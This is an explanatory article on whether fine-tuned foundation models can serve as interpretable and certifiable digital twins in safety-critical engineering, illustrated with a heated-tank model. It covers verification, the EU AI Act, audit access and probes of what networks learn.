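# Interpretability of fine-tuned foundation models used as digital twins in safety-critical engineering

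## What is a fine-tuned foundation model used as a digital twin?

A digital twin is a computational model of one particular physical system, such as a jet engine, a battery or a building, which engineers keep up to date with data from that system, called the physical twin. Many digital twins use an explicit model, whose equations, parameters or diagrams an engineer can read. Some researchers now propose using a foundation model instead, which is a large neural network already trained on broad data. They would fine-tune it, or train it further, on records from the physical twin until it can predict how that system will behave. This saves a good deal of modelling work, but an engineer who wants to check the twin finds a long list of learned numbers instead of equations.

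### Digital models, digital shadows and digital twins

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*, trace digital twins to the simulations NASA used to help bring the Apollo 13 crew home. The term came later, emerging around 2010 from planning work at NASA, according to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). That chapter defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, takes in fresh data from it, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information also has to travel both ways, with sensor readings updating the model and the model's output changing something in the physical system. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) gives the example of a building whose twin monitors it and controls its temperature.

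*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) classifies digital models, shadows and twins by their level of integration, meaning how data move between the physical system and its digital counterpart. In a digital model, people transfer the data manually in both directions. An engineer enters measurements, runs the simulation and decides how to act on the result. In a digital shadow, measurements reach the model automatically, but a person must carry anything back to the physical system. A system counts as a digital twin only when data flow automatically in both directions. By this standard, the literature of the time contained fewer twins than models and shadows.

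The National Academies are less strict about the return path from the twin to the physical system. They accept a twin that supports a human operator's decisions, and one that updates an engine's maintenance plan after each flight without controlling anything in real time. This looser usage matters because many of the models that researchers call foundation-model twins only forecast, and would be digital shadows under the 2018 classification.

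### A heated tank and its explicit model

Take a well-stirred tank of liquid with a heater in it. Its heat capacity C is 400 kJ/K, so 400 kJ of heat will warm the contents by one degree (a little under 100 litres of water would behave this way). The heater supplies Q = 60 kW. The surroundings are at 20 °C, and the tank loses heat to them at a rate set by the heat-transfer coefficient UA = 2 kW/K: for each degree by which the contents are warmer than the surroundings, 2 kW escapes. If T is the temperature of the contents in °C, the heat balance is

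$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - UA\,(T - 20).$$

The left side is the rate at which the contents store heat, and the right side is the heater's power minus the rate of heat loss. The temperature stops changing when the two terms on the right cancel, at T = 20 + Q/UA = 20 + 60/2 = 50 °C. The gap between T and this final value shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap, so T approaches 50 °C exponentially with a time constant of C/UA = 400/2 = 200 s. Every 200 seconds, the gap falls to about 37% of what it was.

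Suppose fouling, a layer of deposit on the wall, halves UA to 1 kW/K. The same two formulas give a final temperature of 80 °C and a time constant of 400 s. Starting from 50 °C, the tank follows T = 80 − 30 exp(−t/400). It reaches only about 54 °C after 60 s and about 69 °C after 400 s, so the fault affects the temperature slowly.

A twin that contains this equation can track the change. When fouling occurs, the temperature starts to rise by 0.075 K per second while the heater still runs at 60 kW. Rearranging the heat balance gives UA = (60 − 400 × 0.075)/(50 − 20) = 1 kW/K. The engineer compares this with the design value of 2 kW/K and sends someone to inspect the wall.

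She can also change it. With UA = 0.5, the formula gives a final temperature of 140 °C. If the liquid is water at ordinary pressure, she will reject that answer at once, because the equation has no term for boiling. Reading an explicit model shows what its author left out as well as what it includes.

### Foundation models, fine-tuning and activations

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku et al., 2025) describes foundation models as large general models that developers pretrain on massive, mixed datasets and users can adapt to many tasks. Pretraining is the first and usually by far the largest round of training. The developer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until it does well at a general task such as predicting the next word or measurement. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training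 on a smaller dataset, which for a digital twin means data from or about one physical system.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Digital Twin Modeling* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data about specific systems and the labour of building accurate simulation models among the main obstacles to digital twin modelling. A base model that has already learned how measurements tend to behave should need fewer records from the plant, and nobody has to write the plant's equations.

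*Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, from parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which modifies only a small subset. It is harder to determine how either method changes the model's internals than how it affects forecasts, and even the effect on forecasts has had limited study. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the fine-tuning of forecasting models largely underexplored.

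A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation. A direction is a fixed list of the same length as the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives one number, the activation's reading along that direction. For example, the activation (3, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). In a large model, activations hold hundreds or thousands of numbers.

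A network may represent a property of its input, such as how quickly the tank is losing heat, as the value along some direction rather than in any single number. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. Finding one takes work because nothing in the network labels it.

Transparency and interpretability are different properties of a model, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is how far outsiders can learn the model's origin, data, design and limits. Interpretability is how far people can understand the way it computes its outputs. A supplier could publish the weights, the training data and a list of known failures, and still not know how the network predicts a temperature. Conversely, a two-line formula is easy to interpret but not transparent if its vendor will not disclose where it came from.

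### Three roles in a twin

*Foundation Models for the Digital Twin Creation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ali, Arcaini and Arrieta, 2024) examines where a foundation model could fit in a digital twin. Cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars and lifts, use software to sense and control physical equipment. The paper divides a twin into a digital twin model, which represents the system and simulates its behaviour, and a digital twin capability, which covers the functions the twin performs, such as warning of an anomaly before it happens.

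Ali and colleagues treat separately the case in which a foundation model only helps to write the twin. A language model might draft the tank's heat balance in Modelica, a language for simulation models, and the engineer could read the draft, correct it and never use the language model again. They cite a study which found that language models did such modelling tasks rather badly, but an engineer can still inspect a bad draft. Inspection becomes difficult when the fine-tuned model itself serves as all or part of the twin, and for that case they distinguish three roles.

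When the foundation model serves only as the digital twin's model, it replaces the heat balance. Conventional software compares the predicted temperature with the measured one, raises alarms and communicates with the plant. Ali and colleagues see a practical advantage in this split, because a slow foundation model can run on a schedule or in batches while the other components handle real-time interaction.

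The foundation model can also supply only the capability. The heat balance then stays, and the network uses it for an additional task, such as flagging unusual patterns in the sensor record or predicting when the wall will need cleaning. Ali and colleagues recommend this arrangement where regulations require a transparent view of the twin, by which they mean an explicit model that engineers can analyse. They add that the explicit model can help maintain the network, since any anomalies it registers that the network handles poorly can trigger another round of fine-tuning.

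In the most ambitious role, a single foundation model serves as the whole twin. It receives the plant's data, predicts, diagnoses and possibly sets the heater. No domain expert has to build or maintain an explicit model, and Ali and colleagues expect the foundation model to one day maintain itself using operational data. They also concede that this approach might not be viable for safety-critical systems.

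What an inspector can check depends on the network's role. If the network fills the capability role, she can still read UA but not the reasoning behind an alarm. If it fills the model role, she can check the alarm rule line by line but not the predictions it is applied to. If the network is the whole twin, she has neither a UA she can read nor an alarm rule she can check.

There is a further complication, which is that a twin has to track its physical twin as it ages. Ali and colleagues propose a component called a tuner that would go on fine-tuning the model continuously and automatically. For the tank's explicit model, the same update changes UA from 2 to 1. For the network it may change a great many weights at once, so an engineer who inspected the model in March could be responsible for a different one in April. (Ali and colleagues use "fine-tuning" broadly enough to include prompt engineering,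 that is, rewording the instructions. Prompting leaves the weights alone and so does not raise this problem.)

### Kinds of base model, and which of them are in use

**Language models** train on text, so measurements have to be given to them as text too. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) reports on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model that researchers trained further to issue control actions for a nuclear reactor. In the first phase of training, the model learned which numeric ranges, orderings and combinations of parameters the equipment can execute. In the second, it learned to match commands to tasks. The researchers then ran it in closed loop with a high-fidelity reactor simulator, so an explicit model computed the physics and the language model issued the control actions.

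*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Software around the twin turns plant data into described events, language-model agents respond with commands, and the twin's interfaces pass the commands to the automation equipment. Fine-tuning raised the larger models' command accuracy to between 95% and 100%. This is accuracy on the researchers' dataset and should not be read as a failure rate for a plant. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes trials on a physical greenhouse testbed that has a digital twin. The trials compared controllers that had only a prompt with controllers that could also query a database or a prediction model, so they are evidence about language models in the capability role more than about fine-tuning.

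**Time-series models** train on large collections of measurements over time and forecast how a series will continue. TimeGPT was an early example. Chronos converts the values into tokens so that a language-model architecture can process them. These models are useful to engineers because most plant data are time series. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026) includes an industrial case study on a virtual sensor, which estimates a quantity from other measurements instead of measuring it with a physical instrument.

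IBM Research's undated case study, *Revolutionizing industries with AI-powered digital twins*, makes the clearest claim of commercial use. It describes a battery model that IBM built with Sphere Energy, a German battery-testing company. The model was pretrained on more than 4,000 tests and information about cell chemistry. After light fine-tuning on a client's data, it uses as few as 50 of a cell's initial charging cycles to predict hundreds more, including the later period when performance drops faster than a linear trend. Sphere reports an error within 1%.

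IBM says that battery and car makers in Europe already use the models. That claim and the 1% figure both come from the companies that sell the product, and the case study gives no test protocol for the 1%. The pretraining data are broad only within the field of batteries, which somewhat stretches the usual meaning of "foundation model".

**Physics-simulation models** train on the output of numerical solvers. They predict the next state of a fluid, a heated solid or an electrical network from its current state. Researchers hope that a model pretrained on many kinds of simulation will adapt to a new one with little data. *Foundation Twins* (Vergara, 2026) proposes such a model for electricity grids. It would simulate the grid on every timescale that matters to an operator, from fast switching transients to long-term planning, obey physical laws throughout, and remain valid when operators reconfigure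 the network.

Vergara doubts that a single large model can do everything. He wants several specialised foundation models, for forecasting, estimating the present state and simulation, with a separate module that chooses actions. This design is arguably easier to inspect than the single model that Ali and colleagues imagine as the whole twin, since the boundaries between its parts are at least visible. *Foundation Twins* is a position paper, and Vergara himself calls digital twins of power systems a concept distant from deployment.

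**Weather models** train mainly on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a numerical model. They forecast the atmosphere's next state from its current one. The National Academies list the atmosphere as a possible physical twin, and forecasters were merging live data with models long before the term "digital twin" was used. Microsoft's Aurora is a foundation model of this kind. Its developers fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution and ocean waves, among other things. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned model, AIFS, operationally since 2025 alongside its physics-based one.

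Foundation models in service forecast the weather and, if IBM's account is right, battery ageing. A person decides what to do with the output, and a wrong forecast can be caught before it does any damage. The systems in which a foundation model issues commands are experiments, in a reactor simulator or on a greenhouse bench. Ali and colleagues propose using a foundation model as the whole twin of a safety-critical plant.

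### A network without a UA

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the heat balance with a fine-tuned time-series model. The model receives the last half hour of temperatures and heater settings and predicts the temperature for the next few minutes. If its training records include both clean and fouled periods, it may well forecast both correctly, because the recent history carries information about how fast the tank is losing heat. But an engineer who wants the current value of UA cannot look it up in the model.

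The National Academies reserve the word "parameters" for numbers that represent attributes of the physical system, such as geometry or material properties. They call a neural network's weights "numerical model parameters", which are part of the approximation. UA is a parameter in the physical sense. The fine-tuned network has many numerical model parameters but no physical ones, unless its designers included them. Some property of its activations may rise and fall with UA, but an investigator would have to establish this by experiment.

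A data-centre twin shows the same thing at a more realistic scale. Jena, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Electromagnetic Transient-level Digital Twins for Data Centers via In-Context Learning*, wanted to predict the very fast swings of voltage and current that follow a jump in computing load or a switch to battery power. Conventional solvers can take hours for one scenario. Jena and colleagues trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on 1,000 simulated configurations of a data centre that differed in such things as the size of the load and the rating of the inverter. (They seem to have borrowed the architecture without the language training, so the network is a close relative of a fine-tuned foundation model and not strictly an example.)

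The configuration, which Jena and colleagues write as θ, corresponds to UA in the tank, and the network never receives it as an input. The network receives 36 pairs of measurements, each a state and the state one step later, and then predicts the state that follows a new one. It uses each prediction as the next query to build up a whole waveform. Its weights stay the same when the configuration changes. Jena and colleagues say that the network identifies the configuration implicitly from the 36 pairs, and they compare it to an algorithm for system identification, the branch of engineering that infers a system's dynamics from its measured behaviour. However, the network returns only voltages and currents, not the estimate of θ that an engineer would get by fitting the parameters of an explicit model and could check against the equipment's rating plate.

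The loss is greatest for questions about conditions that have not happened yet. An engineer with the heat balance can find out what a badly fouled tank would do by entering a smaller UA. With the network, she would have to supply the temperature history of such a tank, which she could get only from a badly fouled tank or from the equation that the network replaced. Some designs keep an explicit model beside the network for reasons like this. Jena and colleagues also needed an explicit model. In their tests, the 36 pairs for each new configuration came from PSCAD, a conventional simulator that specifies every component's parameters.

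## What must engineers show before relying on such a twin?

An engineer can explain the tank's heat balance to a safety reviewer term by term. If a fine-tuned network replaces the heat balance, she needs other evidence that the twin is safe to rely on. Ali and colleagues write that, for safety-critical applications, fine-tuned foundation models without explicit representations "might not be a viable solution". This is one tentative sentence in a discussion paper, with no experiment to support it, but their reasons are clear enough to check one at a time.

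### The viability argument

The argument concerns a foundation model that serves as the whole twin. It has five premises:

1. Such a twin contains no explicit representation of the physical system.
2. Without one, engineers struggle to understand the twin's structure, its behaviour and its interactions with the plant.
3. Interpretability techniques, such as scores for the importance of each input, offer some insight, but less than an explicit model would.
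4. Engineers also struggle to verify and validate the twin sufficiently, although robustness testing and sensitivity analysis might help.
5. In a safety-critical system the twin has to be trustworthy, especially if it interacts with the system directly.

The network lacks an explicit representation by construction, but a designer can avoid this problem by keeping an explicit model beside it. The claim about understanding is less secure, because it assumes that people can follow the explicit model. Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar (2025) point out in *Explainability in Digital Twins* that this becomes harder as simulation models grow. Each rule stays readable, but with enough variables, interactions and random elements, even domain experts cannot trace how an input led to an output. One air-traffic study they review fitted a machine-learned approximation to a simulator, then used SHAP, a method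 that scores each input's contribution, to find out which inputs mattered, even though people had written the simulator's rules. Still, a reviewer can check or change an explicit model one rule at a time, as with UA in the tank, and a large network offers nothing comparable.

The premise about interpretability techniques is a judgement about the methods of 2024, so better methods could weaken it. The only example Ali and colleagues give is feature importance.

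In conventional simulation, verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the results match the real system closely enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction may be and identifies why. In the tank's case, the thermometer is noisy, the records contain few examples of heavy fouling, and someone may have replaced a pump since the training data ended. Engineers abbreviate the three as VVUQ.

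Engineers can validate a network like any other model, since validation needs only predictions and measurements, but conventional verification needs equations, which the network doesn't have. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report on possible uses in the US Department of Energy, concludes that methods for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) like those for traditional models "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models". It proposes checking outputs against physical principles instead, such as conservation laws and consistent units. Engineers can check the tank's forecasts this way. In one minute a 60 kW heater supplies 3,600 kJ, enough to warm the contents by 9 °C. If the contents are already warmer than the surroundings, any forecast of a faster rise breaks conservation of energy.

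A twin that is hard to understand may still be viable. To rule it out, one would have to show that no other evidence can replace an explicit model, and Ali and colleagues don't claim this. They suggest adapting established ways of validating machine-learning models. On this argument, whoever wants to use the twin bears the burden of proof, and how much they must show depends on what the twin does.

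### Advice, alarms and control

Suppose the tank holds an oil that must stay below 120 °C, and fouling cuts UA from 2 to 0.5 kW/K while the heater runs at 60 kW. If the oil starts at 50 °C, the heat balance gives T = 140 − 90 exp(−t/800), with t in seconds, and the oil passes 120 °C after about 20 minutes.

If the twin only advises, for example on when to clean the wall, a person has time to consider its recommendation and can reject it. The viability argument is weakest in this case, provided that the person has something to check the advice against. If the owner has scrapped the heat balance, they may have only the twin's track record, and people tend to go along with a system that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. Wrong advice to skip a cleaning can lead to the same overheated oil, but later.

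A person reviewing the twin's alarms can catch a false alarm by checking the tank, but not a missed alarm, because nothing prompts them to look. A separate thermometer would help with missed alarms. If set to sound at 110 °C, it would go off after about 15 minutes and leave a little over 5 minutes to cut the heater. As long as the plant keeps that thermometer, it loses only the earlier warning if the twin fails. If the owner removes the thermometer because the twin seems more sophisticated, the viability argument applies in full.

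A twin that controls the heater acts before anyone has checked its commands. Those commands also affect the temperatures it reads later, so errors can compound. Accuracy on recorded data cannot rule this out. The National Academies therefore ask for tests with the controller in the loop that measure stability margins, how often the system exceeds its limits, and its worst-case performance. They also call for a conservative fallback controller that takes over when the inputs look unfamiliar or the model misses a deadline.

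The National Academies consider foundation models suitable in the near term for exploratory science, for approximating slower simulations and for advice. They would hold off on using them in control, protection or licensing until there are assurance standards, which do not exist yet. Ali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although the National Academies' main reason is the lack of assurance methods. The National Academies are also more flexible about failure. They would allow a model that proves invalid in some conditions to stay in use where the evidence supports it, or to return to shadow mode, in which operators log its outputs without acting on them.

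The argument is strong, then, when the twin is a controller or an alarm with no independent backup, but much weaker when it gives advice that someone can check. The independent protection around the twin matters about as much as the twin's role.

Ali and colleagues expect a foundation model to lose fidelity by abstracting away detail, and to lose more on a complex system such as a self-driving car than on a simpler one such as a lift. For a twin that only sends alerts when a room's temperature or humidity crosses a threshold, they expect the loss to matter very little.

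### The safety case and five audit questions

Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tank, the main claim might be that the oil will not exceed 120 °C while the twin sets the heater. Supporting claims might be that forecasts stay within a stated error when UA is between 1 and 2, that the plant detects when UA has left this range, and that a separate cut-out works. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an auditor's findings about the network's internals help only with the claims they bear on.

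Different audiences also need different explanations. Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar distinguish explanations for developers, for people who must confirm that a system meets its requirements, for end users, and for outsiders affected by its decisions. A one-line reason for an alarm may be what an operator needs but be useless in a safety case.

An audit of the twin's reasoning has five questions to answer.

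1. **Which inputs drive a prediction?** If operators turn the heater down at the end of every shift, a network could learn to predict the cooling from the time of day and ignore the heater setting. Its forecasts would look excellent until the shifts changed.

2. **Which physical quantities does the model track, and does it use them?** A pattern in the activations might rise and fall with UA and have no effect on the forecast. An auditor who finds the pattern has answered only half the question.

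3. **What relationship does the model apply outside its data?** The tank's true final temperature is 20 + 60/UA. Suppose the records cover UA from 1 to 2 and the network has in effect learned a quadratic that matches the true values at 1, 1.5 and 2. Over the whole range the two curves differ by less than 1 °C. At UA = 0.5, the heat balance gives 140 °C and the quadratic gives 110 °C. This twin would do well on every test drawn from its records, and then forecast that the badly fouled tank stays below its limit.

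4. **Where does the model stop being valid?** The answer should include a boundary and some way for the plant to tell that it has crossed it. This is hard when the boundary depends on something that the model never receives as an input, such as a new oil with a different heat capacity.

5. **What has changed since the last approved version?** The weights may have changed, or the base model, the fine-tuning data or the tank itself. The National Academies warn that even different hardware or software libraries can alter a model's outputs.

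The National Academies say that for high-consequence uses, any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating envelope should require requalification. This is hard to reconcile with the continuous tuning that Ali and colleagues propose. Taken literally, it would mean requalifying a twin every day if it were tuned every night. A plant could tune a copy offline and release it as a new version every few months, but the approved twin would then lag behind the ageing equipment. The National Academies' 2024 report on digital twins in general had already described VVUQ as a continual process, because the physical twin, the model and the decisions it supports all change.

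The 2025 report is also relevant to the questions about inputs and unfamiliar conditions. It warns that a model can reproduce passively observed data and then fail when somebody intervenes. It therefore recommends testing what the model predicts after an operator's action, a change of set point or an equipment fault. Engineers can run these tests without looking inside the network.

### The EU AI Act

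The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a twin can become one in two ways. The European Commission's *Article 6* covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product-safety law applies and requires a third-party assessment. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act also covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

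For an engineering twin, much depends on the definition of "safety component", which the EU changed in July 2026. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

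An alarm twin for the tank would meet this definition because of its purpose. A twin that sets the heater to save energy could meet it too, since its failure can overheat the oil. A twin that gives advice is harder to classify. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, so a supplier has some freedom to describe its twin as an optimiser. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, for critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft guidelines require that the system directly protect physical integrity and exclude functions that merely inform. The Act also exempts some infrastructure systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Cuatrecasas says that under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation is too close to the decision to count as preparatory.

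None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's summary, the amendments moved their start to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in regulated products.

Two articles are relevant to interpretability, and the European Commission publishes both as amended to 27 July 2026. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the accuracy the provider has tested and the known circumstances that could affect it. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. They must list any changes the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment.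 This requirement would matter to anyone running a tuner.

Interpreting an output is a smaller task than interpreting a model. An operator who reads "118 °C in ten minutes" needs to know how large the error usually is and under what conditions the forecast holds, and she can learn both from validation. The words "where applicable" seem to allow a system that cannot provide any explanation of its outputs, but it is unclear how strictly the authorities will read them.

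*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. For the tank, stopping safely can be as simple as cutting the heater, but it is harder for a twin that runs a cooling pump, because shutting off the pump may itself be unsafe. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A provider therefore has to consider such tools, but the article does not name any or set a standard for how faithful they must be.

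The Act's clearest requirement for an explanation is in Article 86, which gives people a right to one when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them, but the article excludes critical infrastructure. For a twin of a water or power network, the Act requires documentation, tested performance and workable oversight, but not an explanation of how the model computes its forecasts.

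Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to some product areas, including aviation. Instead, the EU's aviation rules for AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out. Machinery is now treated similarly. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission is to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

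### Regulators and standards bodies outside the Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for explanations more directly than the AI Act does. The second issue of its AI concept paper, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists a crew or works with them as a team. It separates explainability for the engineers, certifiers and accident investigators who examine a system from explainability for the people who operate it. It also assumes that a model stays frozen once approved, which rules out tuning it in service. The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA first proposed formal provisions on AI trustworthiness, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

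ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It classifies AI technology by whether existing functional-safety standards can cover it as they stand, only with additional methods, or not at all, and it separately considers how the AI is used. It also suggests having a simpler, conventional system supervise the AI, much as the thermometer supervises the alarm twin. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is planned to replace it.

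The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. It offers considerations for developers and creates no new rules. The regulators say the scrutiny a system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how autonomously it acts, and they expect existing nuclear safety practice to apply where possible.

The National Academies call interpretability critical to trust, alongside VVUQ and reproducibility, but they hardly mention it in the acceptance criteria they sketch. For discovery science they suggest reproducible results and checks against physics. For regulatory use they add records of where the data and model came from, and validated uncertainty estimates. For real-time control they want guaranteed timing, tests of interventions and documented fail-safe behaviour. A team could in principle meet all of these without examining the network's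 internals, so interpretability would belong in the safety case only if it helped engineers answer a question that the tests leave open. Tests of the quadratic twin can leave such a question open if none of them includes a badly fouled tank.

### Queries, weights and training data

How much of the audit anyone can carry out depends on what the model's supplier lets them have.

An auditor who has only query access can send inputs and read outputs. She can raise the heater setting in an otherwise unchanged history and see whether the forecast changes. If she has a simulator, she can also generate the history of a badly fouled tank and send that. But she cannot read the activations, so she can't tell whether the model tracks UA. If the supplier hosts the model, she also has to trust the supplier's claim that this month's version is the one she tested.

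With the weights, she can run the model herself, read and alter its activations, and keep an exact copy of the approved version. If she also has the base model's weights, she can compare the network before and after fine-tuning. She can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, so she also needs the training data to check whether it included heavy fouling or any of her test records. If it included the test records, a good score on them would mean little.

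A fine-tuned twin splits this access between two companies. The plant's owner normally holds the fine-tuning records, while the base model's supplier holds the pretraining data and sometimes the weights. Among time-series models, anyone can download the weights of Chronos, but users reach TimeGPT through its developer's service. The National Academies warn that proprietary weights, restricted data and closed infrastructure often prevent rigorous verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Secure interfaces can let outsiders test a model that its owner will not hand over, though this takes technical work and coordination.

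Under the amended AI Act, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk twin becomes the twin's provider, with all the duties this brings. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a plant owner should check for this restriction before fine-tuning.

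Suppliers of models and components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An auditor has the weights of an open model, but the Act does not say that "technical access" to a closed model includes its weights, and a supplier could argue that a test interface is enough. The auditor could then test the twin's behaviour but could not look for UA in its activations.

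## Do accurate predictions show that the model has learned the physics?

Suppose the tank's owner logs the heater power Q and the settled temperature T for a year while the wall stays clean, so UA is 2 kW/K in every record. The heat balance gives T = 20 + Q/UA. A network that has learned T = 20 + Q/2, where the 2 is a constant that does not depend on the wall, fits the records just as well. At 60 kW both formulas give 50 °C. If fouling then halves UA, the tank settles at 80 °C, but the network still predicts 50 °C.

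Ten more years of data from the clean tank would not distinguish the two formulas, because they agree wherever UA is 2. Testing them on held-out records doesn't help either, since those also come from the clean tank. A preference for simple formulas would, if anything, favour the wrong one, which has one variable fewer. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit the data and the data give no way to decide between them. Records from a fouled tank would rule out T = 20 + Q/2 but, as with the quadratic twin, would not determine what happens beyond the worst fouling on record.

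When a network extrapolates beyond its training data, its predictions depend on its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to choose when several fit the data. The no-free-lunch theorem states, roughly, that if any function at all could have produced the data, no learner extrapolates better on average than any other. A learner that extrapolates well on physical systems must therefore favor the kinds of functions that describe those systems. A fine-tuned twin gets its bias partly from its architecture and partly from pretraining, and its forecast accuracy under familiar conditions doesn't reveal what that bias is.

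### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this, called an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, the probe examines only the model's predictions, not its activations. The investigator first names a state, meaning the physical facts that, according to some theory, everything else depends on. For the tank, the state is just whether the wall is clean or fouled.

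1. Invent a small task whose answer depends only on the state. Here, flip a coin for each state to decide whether its label is 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on a few labelled examples.
3. Have the copy label some new examples.
4. Repeat with many tasks, and compare the labels that pairs of examples receive.

The labels are meaningless on purpose. All they can reveal is which examples the model treats as alike.

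Write φ(x) for the state of example x, and m(x) for the label it receives from a copy fine-tuned on one of the tasks. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same label to examples in the same state (respecting state), and D-IB measures whether it gives different labels to examples in different states (distinguishing state).

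Suppose each copy receives two labelled examples, a clean tank that settled at 35 °C and a fouled tank that settled at 80 °C, and must then label four new tanks. One imaginary model labels them by the condition of the wall, while another copies the label of whichever example is closer in temperature.

| Tank | Heater | Wall | Settles at | Model that goes by the wall copies | Model that goes by temperature copies |
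|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 kW | clean | 50 °C | the clean example | the clean example |
| B | 30 kW | clean | 35 °C | the clean example | the clean example |
| C | 60 kW | fouled | 80 °C | the fouled example | the fouled example |
| D | 30 kW | fouled | 50 °C | the fouled example | the clean example |

The coin flips give the clean and fouled states different labels in half of the tasks and the same label in the other half. The model that labels tanks by their walls always gives A and B the same label, and C and D the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its labels for a clean and a fouled tank match in half of the tasks, so its D-IB is 0.5, the best score possible with coin-flip labels. The model that labels tanks by temperature mislabels tank D whenever the two states have different labels. C and D therefore match only half the time, which lowers R-IB to 0.75. D also always matches A and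 B, although their walls are different, which lowers D-IB to 0.25.

A model that gave all four tanks the same label would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so the test needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect.

When the state is a set of continuous quantities, two examples are rarely in exactly the same state, so Vafa and colleagues measure how well the prediction for one example can be worked out from the prediction for another, across all the tasks. They compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple learner given the true state as input. The method can only test a theory that somebody has already written down. A low score shows that the model doesn't generalise according to the proposed state, but doesn't show what it uses instead.

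### A network trained on orbits

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems under Newton's laws and wrote each one out as a sequence of 1,000 positions, rounding every coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The model had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens (a token is one item in a sequence).

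On solar systems it had not seen, the transformer's predictions had an R² (the share of the variation they account for) above 0.9999. Even a simple forecast would score high here, because a planet moves so little between observations. Going by the paper's error figures, repeating the last position already removes about 99.8% of the squared error left by guessing the orbit's average. The transformer's squared error was still some 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

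For the probe, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues built 100 synthetic tasks, each with 100 examples in which the answer was a linear function of that state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. The oracle's extrapolations followed an entirely different pattern.

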